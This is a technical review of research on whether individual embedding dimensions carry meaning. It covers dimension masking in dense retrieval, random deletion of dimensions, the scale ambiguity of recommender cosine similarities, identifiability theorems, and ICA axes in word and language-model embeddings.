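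On SciFact, which asks a system to match scientific claims with research abstracts, the full 4,096-dimensional embeddings of Qwen-8B scored 0.783. Masks from DIME, based on the top search result, reached 0.785. The trained selector reached 0.883 with 32% of the dimensions. (Another table in the paper lists 0.899 for what appears to be the same setup.)

Wu and colleagues tried keeping from 2% to 100% of the dimensions, in steps of two points, and reported the highest test score, which favors the methods that select dimensions. The effect is small here, because keeping a fixed 30% still gives 0.881. Across seven encoders and three datasets, the score at 30% was never more than 0.008 below the peak.

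With Qwen-8B on SciFact, the gain comes from the relevance judgments, and selecting dimensions adds nothing to it. A supervised adapter, which learns one linear transformation for all queries and documents and deletes no dimensions, also scored 0.883. When Wu and colleagues trained the selector on queries written by a language model instead of human judgments, its best score was only 0.785.

Selection seems to help elsewhere. Even with the fraction fixed at 30%, the selector beat the adapter in 15 of the 21 combinations of encoder and dataset. On MS MARCO, a collection of web searches, it scored 0.709 with Qwen-8B, against 0.698 for the adapter and 0.646 for the full embeddings. Training on artificial queries also worked much better on MS MARCO, where its best score was 0.697.

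The selected dimensions vary greatly between queries. For Qwen-8B and GritLM, another encoder with 4,096 dimensions, Wu and colleagues took the 2,048 dimensions that the selector ranked highest for each query. For each pair of queries, they divided the number of dimensions both used by the number either used. This ratio averaged between 0.336 and 0.369 over 20,000 pairs. Two random halves of the dimensions would give a ratio of about 0.333, so the encoders have no large fixed set of dimensions that is important for every query.

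Queries with similar embeddings tended to share more of their selected dimensions, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.54. Wu and colleagues see this as support for interpreting the selections, but it is weak support because a one-layer network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, whatever the dimensions mean.

### Deleting dimensions at random

A mask that keeps half the dimensions without hurting the results has not necessarily found the half that matters, because a random half can do nearly as well. In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) tested random halves across six encoders and 26 tasks. These typically kept at least 90% of the original performance in search and 95% in classification, and ten different random selections gave similar results.

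Deleting dimensions at random is a form of sampling. The difference between two documents' scores is a sum over all dimensions, and doubling the sum of a random half of the terms gives an estimate of it. For featureless unit vectors with 768 dimensions, if the two documents have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.04. The deletion will usually preserve the documents' order if their scores differ by 0.1, but will often reverse it if they differ by only 0.01. The estimate would be much less reliable if a few dimensions determined the ranking, because a random half would often miss them.

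Takeshita and colleagues also checked whether unevenly spread embeddings, correlated dimensions or a few outlier dimensions could explain the small losses, but none did. For five of the six encoders, removing the outlier dimensions affected results no more than removing the same number of other dimensions. The exception was E5-Mistral, which scored 0.651 on search without its 32 outlier dimensions and 0.626 without 32 others. Parupudi had also found that E5-Mistral's variance was concentrated.

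They then removed one dimension at a time. For 430 of E5-large's 1,024 dimensions, the removal slightly raised the average classification score. They argue that deleting dimensions at random lowers performance only a little because it removes harmful dimensions along with useful ones. But most of the changes were in the fourth decimal place, so many of the 430 may count as harmful only by chance.

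Removing dimensions hurts search more than other tasks. Tsukagoshi and Sasano found that performance on search and sentence similarity fell steadily as they reduced the number of dimensions, while classification lost the least. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) reports that the encoder gte-Qwen2 kept nearly all its performance on other tasks down to 256 dimensions, but its search performance had already dropped at 1,024.

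A random half of an embedding's dimensions performs almost as well as the full embedding, so matching the full embedding with a chosen half isn't enough to show that those dimensions are special. A clear improvement over the full embedding, or over random masks of the same size, would be better evidence. DIME with a good extra document clearly improves on the full embedding, as does the trained selector.

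But a mask can also improve results by fitting the test data. In *When Reducing Representations Improves Performance*, Pasin, Faggioli and colleagues searched for the best mask for each query with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best masks found so far. The algorithm had access to the human relevance judgments. Its masks kept an average of 55 to 59 of the 768 dimensions and raised nDCG@10 from between 0.45 and 0.74 with the full embeddings to between 0.95 and 0.98.

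The search could try up to 50,000 masks for each query and used the same relevance judgments to choose and score them. The nearly perfect results therefore show how flexible masks are, but don't establish that the other 92% of dimensions are useless or harmful. Pasin and colleagues also report that a single mask learned on one dataset works on others without loss. This test is fairer because it scores the mask on new judgments, but the random deletions suggest that many masks would lose little performance.

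### Usefulness for ranking and meaning

A high DIME score means only that a dimension adds a lot to the similarity between the query and one document. If keeping such dimensions improves the ranking, they helped separate relevant documents from others for that query. We can't tell from either fact what a dimension encodes. For the query about active margins, a useful dimension might reflect geology, or it might reflect passages that define a term, which often answer a "what is" question well.

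Telling these apart would require inspecting the texts with the highest values on the dimension and testing the resulting guess on new texts. Faggioli and colleagues don't attempt this, and write that the meaning of the dimensions "cannot be interpreted". Pasin and colleagues also write that it is unknown. Their experiments measure only ranking, so they don't show whether any dimension has a consistent meaning.

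It is also unclear whether DIME's gains depend on the particular dimensions the encoder stores. The signal-and-noise model works equally well on any axes, because noise that is independent and equally strong on every dimension stays that way after rotation. A simple check would be to apply the same random rotation to all queries and documents, which changes no score in the full search, and run DIME again. If the gains remained, they would not depend on the encoder's own dimensions, and there would be little point in asking what each selected dimension means.

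## Recommender embeddings: the same model with different cosine similarities

Rotating the axes of an embedding changes each dimension's contribution but not the cosine. In some recommender systems, even the cosine is arbitrary, because rescaling individual dimensions changes it without changing any prediction.

Many recommenders apply matrix factorization to a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. If the items are films, the entries record who watched what. The model learns an embedding for every user and item, and predicts a user's interest in an item by the dot product of their embeddings. Practitioners often compute the cosine similarity between item embeddings afterwards to find similar items, although the model uses cosine similarity in neither training nor prediction. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024)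 shows that these similarities can depend on a choice that training leaves open.

### Stretching a dimension without changing a prediction

A prediction is a sum of products p_i q_i, where p is the user's embedding and q is the item's. Suppose we multiply dimension i of every user by a number D_i and divide dimension i of every item by the same number. Each product stays the same:

(D_i p_i) × (q_i / D_i) = p_i q_i

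The numbers can differ between dimensions. If D is the diagonal matrix of these numbers, the rows of P are the user vectors, and the rows of Q are the item vectors, then (PD)(QD⁻¹)ᵀ = PQᵀ.

The cosine between two items u and v does change, because both have been divided by D_i. If u′ and v′ are the rescaled vectors, the contribution of dimension i becomes

c_i = (u_i v_i / D_i²) / (|u′| |v′|)

Take two items, (1, 1) and (1, −1), and two users, (3, 1) and (3, −1). The model predicts scores of 4 and 2 for the first user and 2 and 4 for the second. Every row of this table gives those same four predictions:

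| Change to the items | Items | Users | Contributions | Item cosine | Sum of all squared coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1), (1, −1) | (3, 1), (3, −1) | 0.5, −0.5 | 0 | 24 |
| First dimension doubled | (2, 1), (2, −1) | (1.5, 1), (1.5, −1) | 0.8, −0.2 | 0.6 | 16.5 |
| Second dimension doubled | (1, 2), (1, −2) | (3, 0.5), (3, −0.5) | 0.2, −0.8 | −0.6 | 28.5 |
| First dimension times √3 | (1.73, 1), (1.73, −1) | (1.73, 1), (1.73, −1) | 0.75, −0.25 | 0.5 | 16 |

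Multiplying the first item dimension by s gives a cosine of (s² − 1)/(s² + 1), so a suitable s produces any value between −1 and 1. The same is true of any pair of items with at least one positive and one negative product. But rescaling never changes the sign of a product, so if all the products are positive, the cosine stays positive.

The per-dimension products that sum to a prediction are safer to interpret than those that sum to an item–item cosine, because rescaling the dimensions doesn't change them, although mixing the dimensions still does.

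### When the penalty leaves the scale open

Training usually includes regularization, a penalty that discourages the model from fitting noise. Whether D is arbitrary depends on the form of the penalty. Steck and colleagues give each item two vectors, one in a matrix A and one in a matrix B. A user's embedding is the sum of the A vectors of the items that the user consumed, and an item's embedding is its B vector. With X as the data table, the predictions are XABᵀ. The two training objectives they compare are

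first: ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

second: ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first objective depends on A and B only through their product ABᵀ. Replacing A with AD and B with BD⁻¹ leaves that product unchanged, so all the rows of the table would be equally good solutions. The same is true of replacing A with AM and B with B(M⁻¹)ᵀ for any invertible matrix M, so the dimensions can also mix.

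The second objective penalizes users and items separately, which removes the freedom to rescale. The last column of the table shows this penalty without the factor λ. The embedding in the last row has a penalty of 16, the minimum among all embeddings that give the four predictions. Only rotations of that embedding reach the same minimum, so the item cosine is fixed at 0.5. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the cosines from this objective are the best measure of similarity. The second objective may also be less accurate, since they cite earlier experiments in which the first predicted held-out data better.

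### An item that resembles only itself

The first objective has an exact solution. The singular value decomposition writes the data table as X = UΣVᵀ, where the columns of V are perpendicular directions of length one and Σ holds their strengths σ_i. The best product is

ABᵀ = V S Vᵀ, where S is diagonal with entries 1/(1 + λ/σ_i²)

Nothing determines how to divide S between A and B. One option is to give all of it to A, which leaves B = V. If the model has as many dimensions as there are items, V is square and its rows are perpendicular too, so every pair of different items has a cosine of zero. The two items in the first row of the table are a small example.

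Assigning all of S to B instead changes the item cosines but not the predictions. The cosines between users then equal the cosines between their rows in the raw data, as if the model had learned nothing about which users are alike.

Real recommenders have far fewer dimensions than items, so their items can't all be perpendicular. With 1,000 items in 50 dimensions, the root mean square of the cosines between different items is at least 0.14, whatever the scaling.

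Steck and colleagues used those sizes in a simulation with 20,000 users. They assigned the items at random to five clusters, gave the items unequal popularity, and had each user choose items based on that user's preferences for the clusters. They then trained models with 50 dimensions and plotted the item cosines for three scalings of the first objective's solution and for the second objective's solution. The cosines differed greatly across the four plots, even though the researchers avoided extreme scalings.

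They compared the plots by eye and did not score how well each recovered the clusters. The simulation therefore shows that reasonable choices give very different cosines, but not how often ordinary training produces bad ones.

### Training on cosine, standardizing, or returning to the data

As one remedy, Steck and colleagues suggest training the model on cosine similarity itself. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) argues that this answers the whole objection. If every item vector must have length one during training, stretching a dimension generally violates that constraint, so the scale of each dimension is no longer arbitrary. Scaling the vectors to length one after training doesn't help, because their directions already depend on D. Bouhsine therefore accepts the warning for recommenders trained on dot products, but not for models such as CLIP that compute cosines during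 training.

The published proof has a gap, because changes on different dimensions can cancel and leave an item's length unchanged. The items (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) both have length one. Multiplying their first coordinates by 1.22 and their second by 0.71 gives (0.87, 0.50) and (0.87, −0.50), which still have length one, but their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.5. The claim holds if the items' squared coordinates are varied enough, which is likely in a large catalogue.

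Training on cosine can also make recommendations worse. *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) compares versions of LightGCN, a widely used recommender. The version trained on dot products scored 5.36 when it ranked items by dot product and 3.19 when it ranked them by cosine. The version trained on cosine scored 4.66 with cosine and 4.00 with dot products. Each version scored higher with the measure it was trained on. These scores measure how well each version matches items to users, so they don't show which is better at finding similar items.

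Steck and colleagues also suggest standardizing the data before training, or otherwise correcting for popularity. This may improve the similarities, but it doesn't remove the arbitrary scale, because the first objective still depends only on ABᵀ. Standardizing the embeddings after training would cancel any diagonal D, but not a transformation that mixes dimensions.

The remaining option is to compare the items' predicted scores instead of their embeddings. In the example, the first item's predicted scores for the two users are (4, 2) and the second item's are (2, 4). The cosine between these vectors is 0.8 in every row of the table, because the predictions don't change. Each dimension is now a known user rather than an arbitrary axis, and each user contributes 0.4 to the cosine.

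Some recommenders compute cosines between columns of the original data instead of between embeddings. Daniëls, De Pauw and Goethals (2026) describe cosine as a heuristic there too, but show in *Theoretically Sound Item Similarity Measures for Recommender Systems* that it is the solution to a specific optimization problem. They also derive two alternatives from explicit probability models.

### From linear models to deep ones

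Steck and colleagues prove their result only for linear models. They expect, without proving or testing it, that deep models have similar or larger problems, because training often applies different kinds of regularization to different layers, and each kind implicitly sets a scale.

Identifiability results support part of that expectation. These are proofs of which transformations of an embedding leave the trained model equally good. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) studies models that give each possible answer y to an input x a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where f can be any deep network and g(y) is a vector for the answer. Image classifiers, BERT and GPT-2 all have this form.

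The proof compares two answers, a and b. The sum that normalizes the probabilities cancels, which leaves

log P(a | x) − log P(b | x) = f(x) · (g(a) − g(b))

If two models give the same probabilities, the right-hand side must be the same for both. With d dimensions, d suitable pairs of answers give d equations, and solving them shows that one model's embeddings are the other's multiplied by a single invertible matrix. This requires at least d + 1 possible answers. GPT-2 has about 50,000 possible tokens and easily meets this condition, but a classifier with ten classes and hundreds of dimensions does not.

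An invertible matrix can stretch dimensions as well as rotate them. As with the first objective, the predictions of these deep models therefore don't determine the cosines between their final embeddings. Regularization or the course of training may still lead to one particular scaling of the dimensions, but other scalings would fit the data equally well.

The theorem requires identical probabilities, and nearly identical ones are not enough. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) constructs two models whose embeddings no linear map can match. As the answer vectors g(y) get longer, both models assign almost all the probability for each input to the same answer. They still assign different probabilities to the unlikely answers, but those probabilities are so small that the difference between the predictions approaches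 zero. The researchers also found very different embeddings in image classifiers that performed about equally well on CIFAR-10.

### Unit length leaves a rotation

If both encoders must produce vectors of length one, as in CLIP, rotation is the only change to the embeddings that preserves the cosines between images and texts. Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*. If two models with the same number of dimensions agree on these cosines, a linear map connects their embeddings. The map must keep every image embedding's length at one, so it can't stretch anything if the images are varied enough to test it in all directions. With 512 dimensions, this takes at least 131,328 different image embeddings, far fewer than CLIP saw in training.

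Real models fit the theory fairly well. Gupta and colleagues compared CLIP models trained by different organizations, and CLIP with SigLIP and FLAVA. Before alignment, two models' embeddings of the same pet photograph had a cosine similarity near zero. Subtracting the means and applying one rotation raised it to between about 0.8 and 0.9. The same rotation, fitted only on images, also aligned the text embeddings. A general linear map aligned the images more closely than the rotation did, but the text less well.

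Retraining a recommender can change what each numbered dimension encodes. *Orthogonal Low Rank Embedding Stabilization* (2025) compares versions of one recommender trained two weeks apart. The same item's old and new embeddings had an average cosine of 0.04, which rose to 0.82 once both versions used a common set of axes. A label such as "dimension 17 encodes comedies" would not have applied to the new version without that alignment.

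Other identifiability results compare an embedding with the true factors behind the data, such as an object's size and position. Zimmermann and colleagues proved in 2021 that, under certain assumptions, the contrastive loss recovers these factors up to rotation. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) notes that the result requires the variation within matched pairs to be equally strong in all directions. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that when the pairs are not diverse enough, an embedding that distorts the factors can have a lower loss than any that only rotates them.

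*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul et al., 2024) proves a similar result for classifiers. If each class forms a round cluster of factors on a sphere, an ordinary classifier recovers the factors up to a linear map. If, in addition, every training example is its own class and the class vectors have length one, it recovers them up to a rotation and an overall scale. In simulations with ordinary class labels, a linear map from the embedding explained 99.8% of the variance in the factors when there were five, but only 82.1% when there were twenty.

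### Conditions that fix the axes

Some constraints rule out rotations too. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Low-Interaction-Rank Learning*, work out how much freedom different constraints leave in models that take the dot product of two encoders' outputs. For 50 dimensions, the number of quantities that can vary freely is:

| Constraint | What can still change | Free quantities |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any invertible linear map | 2,500 |
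| Variance one on each dimension of one encoder | Dimensions can still mix | 2,450 |
| Length one for both encoders' vectors | Rotation | 1,225 |
| Whitening of one encoder, uncorrelated dimensions with distinct variances in the other | Order and sign of the dimensions | 0 |

Whitened data stay white under any rotation, so whitening alone would not fix the axes. Adding the condition that the second encoder's dimensions are uncorrelated and have different variances fixes them, because almost any rotation would make those dimensions correlated. Requiring nonnegative or sparse coordinates can also fix the axes under suitable conditions.

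In *Identifiable Contrastive Learning with Automatic Feature Importance Discovery*, Zhang, Wang and Wang (2023) build a similar condition into training. Their method, triCL, replaces the dot product with a weighted sum, s_1 u_1 v_1 + … + s_d u_d v_d, and learns the weights while keeping the dimensions uncorrelated and equal in scale. Rotating two dimensions with different weights would create cross terms such as u_1 v_2, which the formula doesn't contain. So if no two weights are equal, each dimension is fixed at the optimum except for its sign. On ImageNet-100, the images with the highest values in a heavily weighted dimension looked more alike than those for a lightly weighted one.

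A user can also apply the constraints in the last row of Zhao and Li's table after training. Zhao and Li did this to CLIP, using 49 classes of photographs and embeddings reduced to 32 dimensions. One axis separated animals from flowers and fruit, and another distinguished vehicles. The first six axes explained 90% of the variance between natural and manufactured things, compared with 48% for the first six principal directions of the ordinary embeddings. The transformation preserves the dot products between images and texts but stretches the image space, which changes the cosines between images.

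Zhao and Li conclude that the individual coordinates of CLIP-like models have no intrinsic meaning. However, their theorem covers only the training loss. A few stored coordinates separate CLIP's images from its texts, which suggests that influences other than the loss favor some axes.

Even the constraints that fix the axes work poorly when two dimensions are almost equally strong, because a small error in the data can mix them. In Zhao and Li's simulations, reducing the smallest gap between the squared strengths from 0.90 to 0.23 raised the error in the recovered axes from 0.04 to 0.25. The error also fell with the square root of the sample size, so recovering an axis with half the gap takes about four times as much data for the same accuracy.

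## Word vectors: "ultraviolet" and "light" on rotated axes

When training does not determine the axes of an embedding, researchers can choose them based on how the items are distributed. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for axes on which most items have values near zero and a few have very large ones. Yamagiwa and colleagues applied ICA to 300-dimensional GloVe vectors for 400,000 words, then split the cosine similarity of word pairs into contributions from dimensions with names such as "spectrum" and "chemistry".

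### From stored axes to independent components

The method has five steps:

1. Subtract each dimension's mean over all words.
2. Rotate the axes so that the first points in the direction of greatest variance, the second in the direction of greatest remaining variance, and so on. This is principal component analysis (PCA), and it leaves the dimensions uncorrelated.
3. Divide each dimension by its standard deviation, which completes the whitening.
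4. Rotate the axes again, so that the values on each one are as far from a bell curve as possible. This is the ICA step.
5. Scale each word's vector to length one.

After step 3 the words have the same variance in every direction, so variance can't distinguish one rotation from another. ICA uses the shape of the distribution instead. Suppose two unrelated topics each concern one word in a hundred, and a word has a coordinate of 10 on its own topic and 0 on the other. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, a word from either topic has a coordinate of about 7 or −7 on both new axes. Each new axis mixes the two topics, and the values on it are closer to a bell curve. Excess kurtosis, a measure of heavy tails that is zero for a bell curve, falls by exactly half. ICA undoes this mixing by searching for the rotation that makes the values on each axis least like a bell curve. It can't work if the words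 follow a bell curve in every direction, because then all rotations look the same.

ICA doesn't determine which end of an axis is positive, so Yamagiwa and colleagues flip each axis where needed to make its longer tail positive. They then name the axis from the words with the highest coordinates. On axis 194 these are "light", "ultraviolet", "infrared", "sunlight" and "uv", and they call the axis "spectrum". The top words on principal axis 80 are "zhongshan", "solar", "optical" and "shyh", which don't suggest a name. Naming takes judgment even when the top words are clearly related, since "shadows" and "glow" also rank among the top ten on axis 194 and "brightness" might have been as good a name.

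### Whitening changes the score

The two rotations preserve every cosine, but subtracting the means and dividing by the standard deviations do not. Suppose two dimensions have means of zero and standard deviations of 4 and 1, and two words have the vectors (4, 1) and (4, −0.5), with a cosine of 0.93. Whitening changes the vectors to (1, 1) and (1, −0.5), and their cosine falls to 0.32.

The contributions therefore explain the similarity of the transformed vectors, not a score that a search engine computed from the original GloVe vectors. The original dot product, written in ICA coordinates, would also contain cross terms, such as one word's "spectrum" coordinate times the other's "chemistry" coordinate, because the ICA directions are generally not perpendicular in the original space.

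Whitening usefully removes the arbitrary scale found in some recommender embeddings. Two embeddings that differ only by stretching or mixing their dimensions have identical cosines after centering and whitening. But whitening also gives every direction equal weight, so the weakest of 300 principal directions, which may be mostly noise, counts as much as the strongest.

### The pair's 300 contributions

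"Ultraviolet" and "light" have a cosine of 0.485 on both the principal axes and the ICA axes, because the two sets of axes differ only by a rotation. But the five largest contributions to the cosine are very different on the two sets. The table also gives p-values from a significance test described below.

| Rank | ICA axis | Contribution | Corrected p-value | Principal axis | Contribution | Corrected p-value |
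|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | spectrum | 0.296 | 3 × 10^−38 | 1 | 0.024 | 0.033 |
| 2 | chemistry | 0.030 | 0.004 | 80 | 0.022 | 0.066 |
| 3 | function words | 0.022 | 0.051 | 131 | 0.020 | 0.114 |
| 4 | boxing | 0.014 | 0.768 | 152 | 0.019 | 0.138 |
| 5 | police | 0.007 | 1 | 60 | 0.017 | 0.290 |

On the "spectrum" ICA axis, "ultraviolet" has a coordinate of 0.535 and "light" has 0.554. Their product makes up 61% of the cosine similarity between the two words. The top words on the "boxing" axis are "welterweight", "heavyweight" and "middleweight", so "light" probably scores high there because of weight classes such as light heavyweight.

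The five largest ICA contributions sum to 0.369. The other 295 dimensions supply the remaining 0.116, about a quarter of the total, at an average of 0.0004 each. These contributions are too small to interpret individually, but together they are more than noise. If we delete the top five dimensions from both word vectors and rescale what is left, the cosine is still about 0.2, while cosines between random pairs have a standard deviation of 0.058. Part of the similarity is therefore spread across many dimensions, even on axes chosen to concentrate it.

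If those 295 products behave like the products of vectors whose entries follow a bell curve, the pair's effective number of dimensions is roughly 6. Two featureless vectors with the same cosine would have about 104.

"Light" and "ultraviolet" are close to a best case. They are the two highest-ranking words on the "spectrum" axis, so no other two words with positive coordinates there have a larger product. This also makes the explanation slightly circular, because the two words helped to name the dimension that explains their similarity, though "infrared", "sunlight" and "uv" would support much the same name.

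A single dimension often matters less in other pairs. "Ultraviolet" and "spacecraft" have a cosine of 0.260, and a "space" dimension contributes 0.155 of it. A dimension named "female" contributes 0.165 of the 0.632 between "woman" and "mother", but only 0.096 of the 0.691 between "woman" and "girl".

### Testing whether a contribution is large

How large must a product be before it is worth naming? Yamagiwa and colleagues compare it with what two unrelated words would produce. They assume that each coordinate of a unit-length vector follows a bell curve with mean zero and variance 1/d. The product z of two independent coordinates then has the density

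(d/π) K_0(d|z|)

where K_0 is a modified Bessel function, a standard function that rises steeply near zero and has long tails. The standard deviation of a coordinate is 1/√d, or 0.058 for 300 dimensions. That of a product is 1/d, or 0.0033. Multiplication therefore makes shared features stand out: the "spectrum" coordinate of "ultraviolet" is 9 standard deviations above zero, but its product with that of "light" is 89.

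The p-value is the probability of a product at least this large under the assumed distribution. With 300 dimensions, about 15 would fall below 0.05 by chance, so the test applies the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by 300 and caps it at 1. At the 0.05 level, the test selects "spectrum" and "chemistry" for the pair and narrowly excludes "function words".

The first principal axis also passes, with a corrected p-value of 0.033, although its contribution is only 0.024. It passes because the test assumes that the words are unrelated. When two words have a cosine of 0.485, their products are larger on average on any set of axes. For featureless vectors at that cosine, at least one of the 300 products would reach 0.024 more than a third of the time. A significant product therefore doesn't show that the dimension is special for the pair. "Spectrum" would also pass against this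 stricter baseline. The result for "chemistry" depends on whether the baseline includes the similarity that "spectrum" supplies.

### A bell-curve test for axes that avoid bell curves

ICA chooses axes on which values don't follow a bell curve, but the test assumes that they do. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, measured how far word vectors depart from a bell curve on each axis and found that they depart much further on ICA axes than on principal axes.

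They support the assumption by comparing it with the coordinates and products of 10,000 random pairs. The histograms match the theoretical curves closely, and one divided by the variance of the coordinates is 300.005, almost exactly d. But this variance would be about 1/300 for nearly any distribution, because the squared coordinates of a unit-length vector sum to 1 and so always average 1/300. The variance of the products is close to 1/d² mainly because whitening gives every dimension the same spread.

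The histograms are better evidence, but they mostly show that coordinates of ordinary size fit the curve. A p-value of 10^−40 depends on the extreme tail, where the fit fails. The vocabulary has 120 million coordinates (400,000 words on 300 axes). If all of them followed the assumed bell curve, the largest would be about 0.33, but "light" has 0.379 on the "function words" axis and 0.554 on "spectrum".

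The bell curve is a more reasonable description of values along an axis that points in a random direction. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, measured one million token embeddings in each layer of three language models and found that values along random directions were nearly bell-shaped, while those along ICA directions had far heavier tails. The test thus shows whether a randomly chosen axis would give such a large product, and for "spectrum" it clearly would not. However, ICA searched through rotations for axes with extreme values, and the correction accounts for 300 axes but not for that search.

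A simple alternative is to rank the pair's product among the products of many other word pairs on the same axis. This needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, though it can't produce a p-value as small as 10^−40.

ICA components also aren't fully independent. Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, checked whether words with large positive or negative values on one axis also tend to have them on another. If two components with variance one are independent, the product of their squares averages 1. For many pairs of axes, the average was not 1. The Bonferroni correction remains valid under such dependence, but two significant dimensions may not be separate reasons for a similarity.

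### Testing the names

If an axis has a clear meaning, its top words should be related in meaning. Yamagiwa and colleagues tested this by taking the top five words on each axis and adding an intruder, a word from the lower half of that axis that ranks in the top tenth on some other axis. They scaled all vectors to length one, then divided the intruder's average distance from the five words by the average distance among the five. The median ratio was 1.40 for ICA axes and 1.06 for principal axes.

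The ratio is calculated from distances in the embedding, so part of the advantage is automatic. If five words all have a coordinate of 0.5 on one axis and share nothing else, each pair has a cosine of 0.25 and is 1.22 apart, while an unrelated word is 1.41 away from each of them. The ratio is already 1.15, whatever the words mean.

In *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, Musil and Mareček (2022) asked three annotators to spot the intruder, a word that didn't belong with the others in a group. The annotators succeeded more often, and agreed with each other more, on ICA axes than on the stored axes of word2vec. The ICA axes usually made sense in only one direction, so an axis's name may not describe what two words share if both have negative coordinates on it.

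Yamagiwa and colleagues also measured how few dimensions the similarity score needs. For each word pair, they kept only the largest products and added them up. The table shows the average rank correlation between these sums and human ratings on eight datasets.

| Products kept | ICA axes | Principal axes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| 50 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
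| 300 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Five ICA products recover about three-quarters of the full correlation, and fifty recover nearly all of it. On SimLex-999, however, five products reach a correlation of only 0.21, compared with 0.40 for all 300. The largest ICA product has a correlation of 0.62 with the full cosine, so it accounts for about 38% of the variation between pairs. For most pairs, one named dimension therefore explains only part of the similarity.

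The names also matched the results of some retrieval tests. Yamagiwa and colleagues built artificial vectors with equal values on two or three named dimensions and zero elsewhere, and searched for the nearest words. "Food" plus "animals" returned "chicken", "meat" and "fish", and "food" plus "plants" returned "vegetables", "tomato" and "potatoes". With all three dimensions, the results included "mushrooms", "fruits" and "figs".

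They then set the "female" coordinate of "woman" to zero without rescaling the vector, which subtracts exactly that dimension's contribution from each score. "Mother", "wife" and "daughter" dropped out of the ten nearest words, and "boy" and "men" entered. The score for "man" rose from 0.679 to 0.720 because its coordinate on that dimension is negative. The words that moved differed consistently by gender, which supports the name "female". However, these are chosen examples, and Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge that some axes have no clear meaning.

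The named dimensions can also separate the senses of a word. In BERT, two occurrences of the noun "shore" had a cosine of 0.299 and large coordinates on a "sea" dimension. The verb in "shore up their finances" had cosines of only 0.054 and 0.128 with the two nouns. Its largest coordinates were on dimensions named "control" and "causative verbs".

### Over 100 axes in five models

Yamagiwa and colleagues applied ICA separately to GloVe, BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and the small model Pythia-160m, using 50,000 token embeddings from each of the last four. They paired GloVe's words with the same words in the other models, correlated every GloVe axis with every axis of each other model, and matched the axes with the highest correlations. Over 100 axes appeared to have the same meaning in all five models. The same procedure found no common axes after PCA, so the matching alone doesn't produce the shared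 axes.

Dimensions with similar meanings can contribute different shares of the cosine in different models. The researchers took "ultraviolet" and "light" from a sentence about tanning salons because that pair had the highest average cosine in the sentence. In Pythia-160m, a "light" dimension contributed 0.388 of the total cosine of 0.699 (56%), and the next largest contribution was 0.022. In GPT-2, a similar dimension contributed 0.186 of 0.576 (32%), and an "elements" dimension contributed 0.089.

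The earlier paper found matching axes across seven languages, and between English word vectors and five image models. It also tested whether the axes depend on the stored coordinates, by randomly rotating and stretching each language's word vectors before the analysis. The task was to translate English words into five other languages. On one set of vectors, matching the ICA axes gave the right translation 43.3% of the time, both with and without the random change. The accuracy of a rotation learned from known translations fell from 78.4% to 20.2%. ICA was unaffected because whitening cancels the stretching and the search for non-bell-shaped axes cancels the rotation. The axes therefore come from how the words are distributed, not from the coordinates a model uses to store them.

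The stored axes agree much less across models. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, matched each stored dimension of one language model with the most similar dimension of another, then measured the correlation between them on new sentences. Between Pythia-160m and twelve other trained models, the correlation averaged 0.27 on the stored axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. It was higher on the stored axes for all twelve models, so those axes aren't completely arbitrary, but a rotation fitted to the task matched the models far better.

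Not every ICA axis is reproducible, even within one set of vectors. FastICA, the usual algorithm, starts from a random rotation and can find different axes each time it runs. In *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024) ran it ten times on 300-dimensional word vectors and grouped the axes that recurred. Only 118 groups in English, 104 in Chinese and 64 in Japanese met their standard for consistency. Of these, 26 had counterparts in all three languages. An axis whose values nearly follow a bell curve is probably hard to recover, because rotating it together with another such axis changes little that ICA can detect.

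Five people who knew all three languages judged whether the matched axes had similar meanings. Their agreement with one another was 0.364 by Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Li and colleagues interpret this as fair agreement between the axes and human judgment, but kappa measures only agreement among the judges.

### Found or imposed?

Because the models agree, the shared axes are unlikely to be accidents of one training run or random start. They probably reflect patterns in the text that all five models learned, such as the tendency of cooking words to appear together. But every comparison used the same criterion to choose the axes, and one criterion will choose similar axes when the word vectors are arranged similarly. Another criterion might produce different axes that agree across models just as well.

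De Varda and colleagues distinguish the claim that an axis recurs in different systems from the claim that it matches a property people can name. Either can be true without the other. For example, an axis for text-formatting habits could recur in every model and mean nothing to a reader.

Results from newer models give some support to the second claim. Liu and Han sampled 150 ICA components from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, and annotators labeled 127 of them with high confidence. They tested labels on new sentences that should or shouldn't activate the component, which is a stricter check than reading the top words. But the sample excluded components on which the algorithm had not converged. On raw GPT-2 embeddings, the algorithm met the usual convergence standard in only 2 of 12 layers. Scaling the embeddings to length one first, and allowing up to 5% of the components in a layer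 to remain unstable, raised this to 10 layers.

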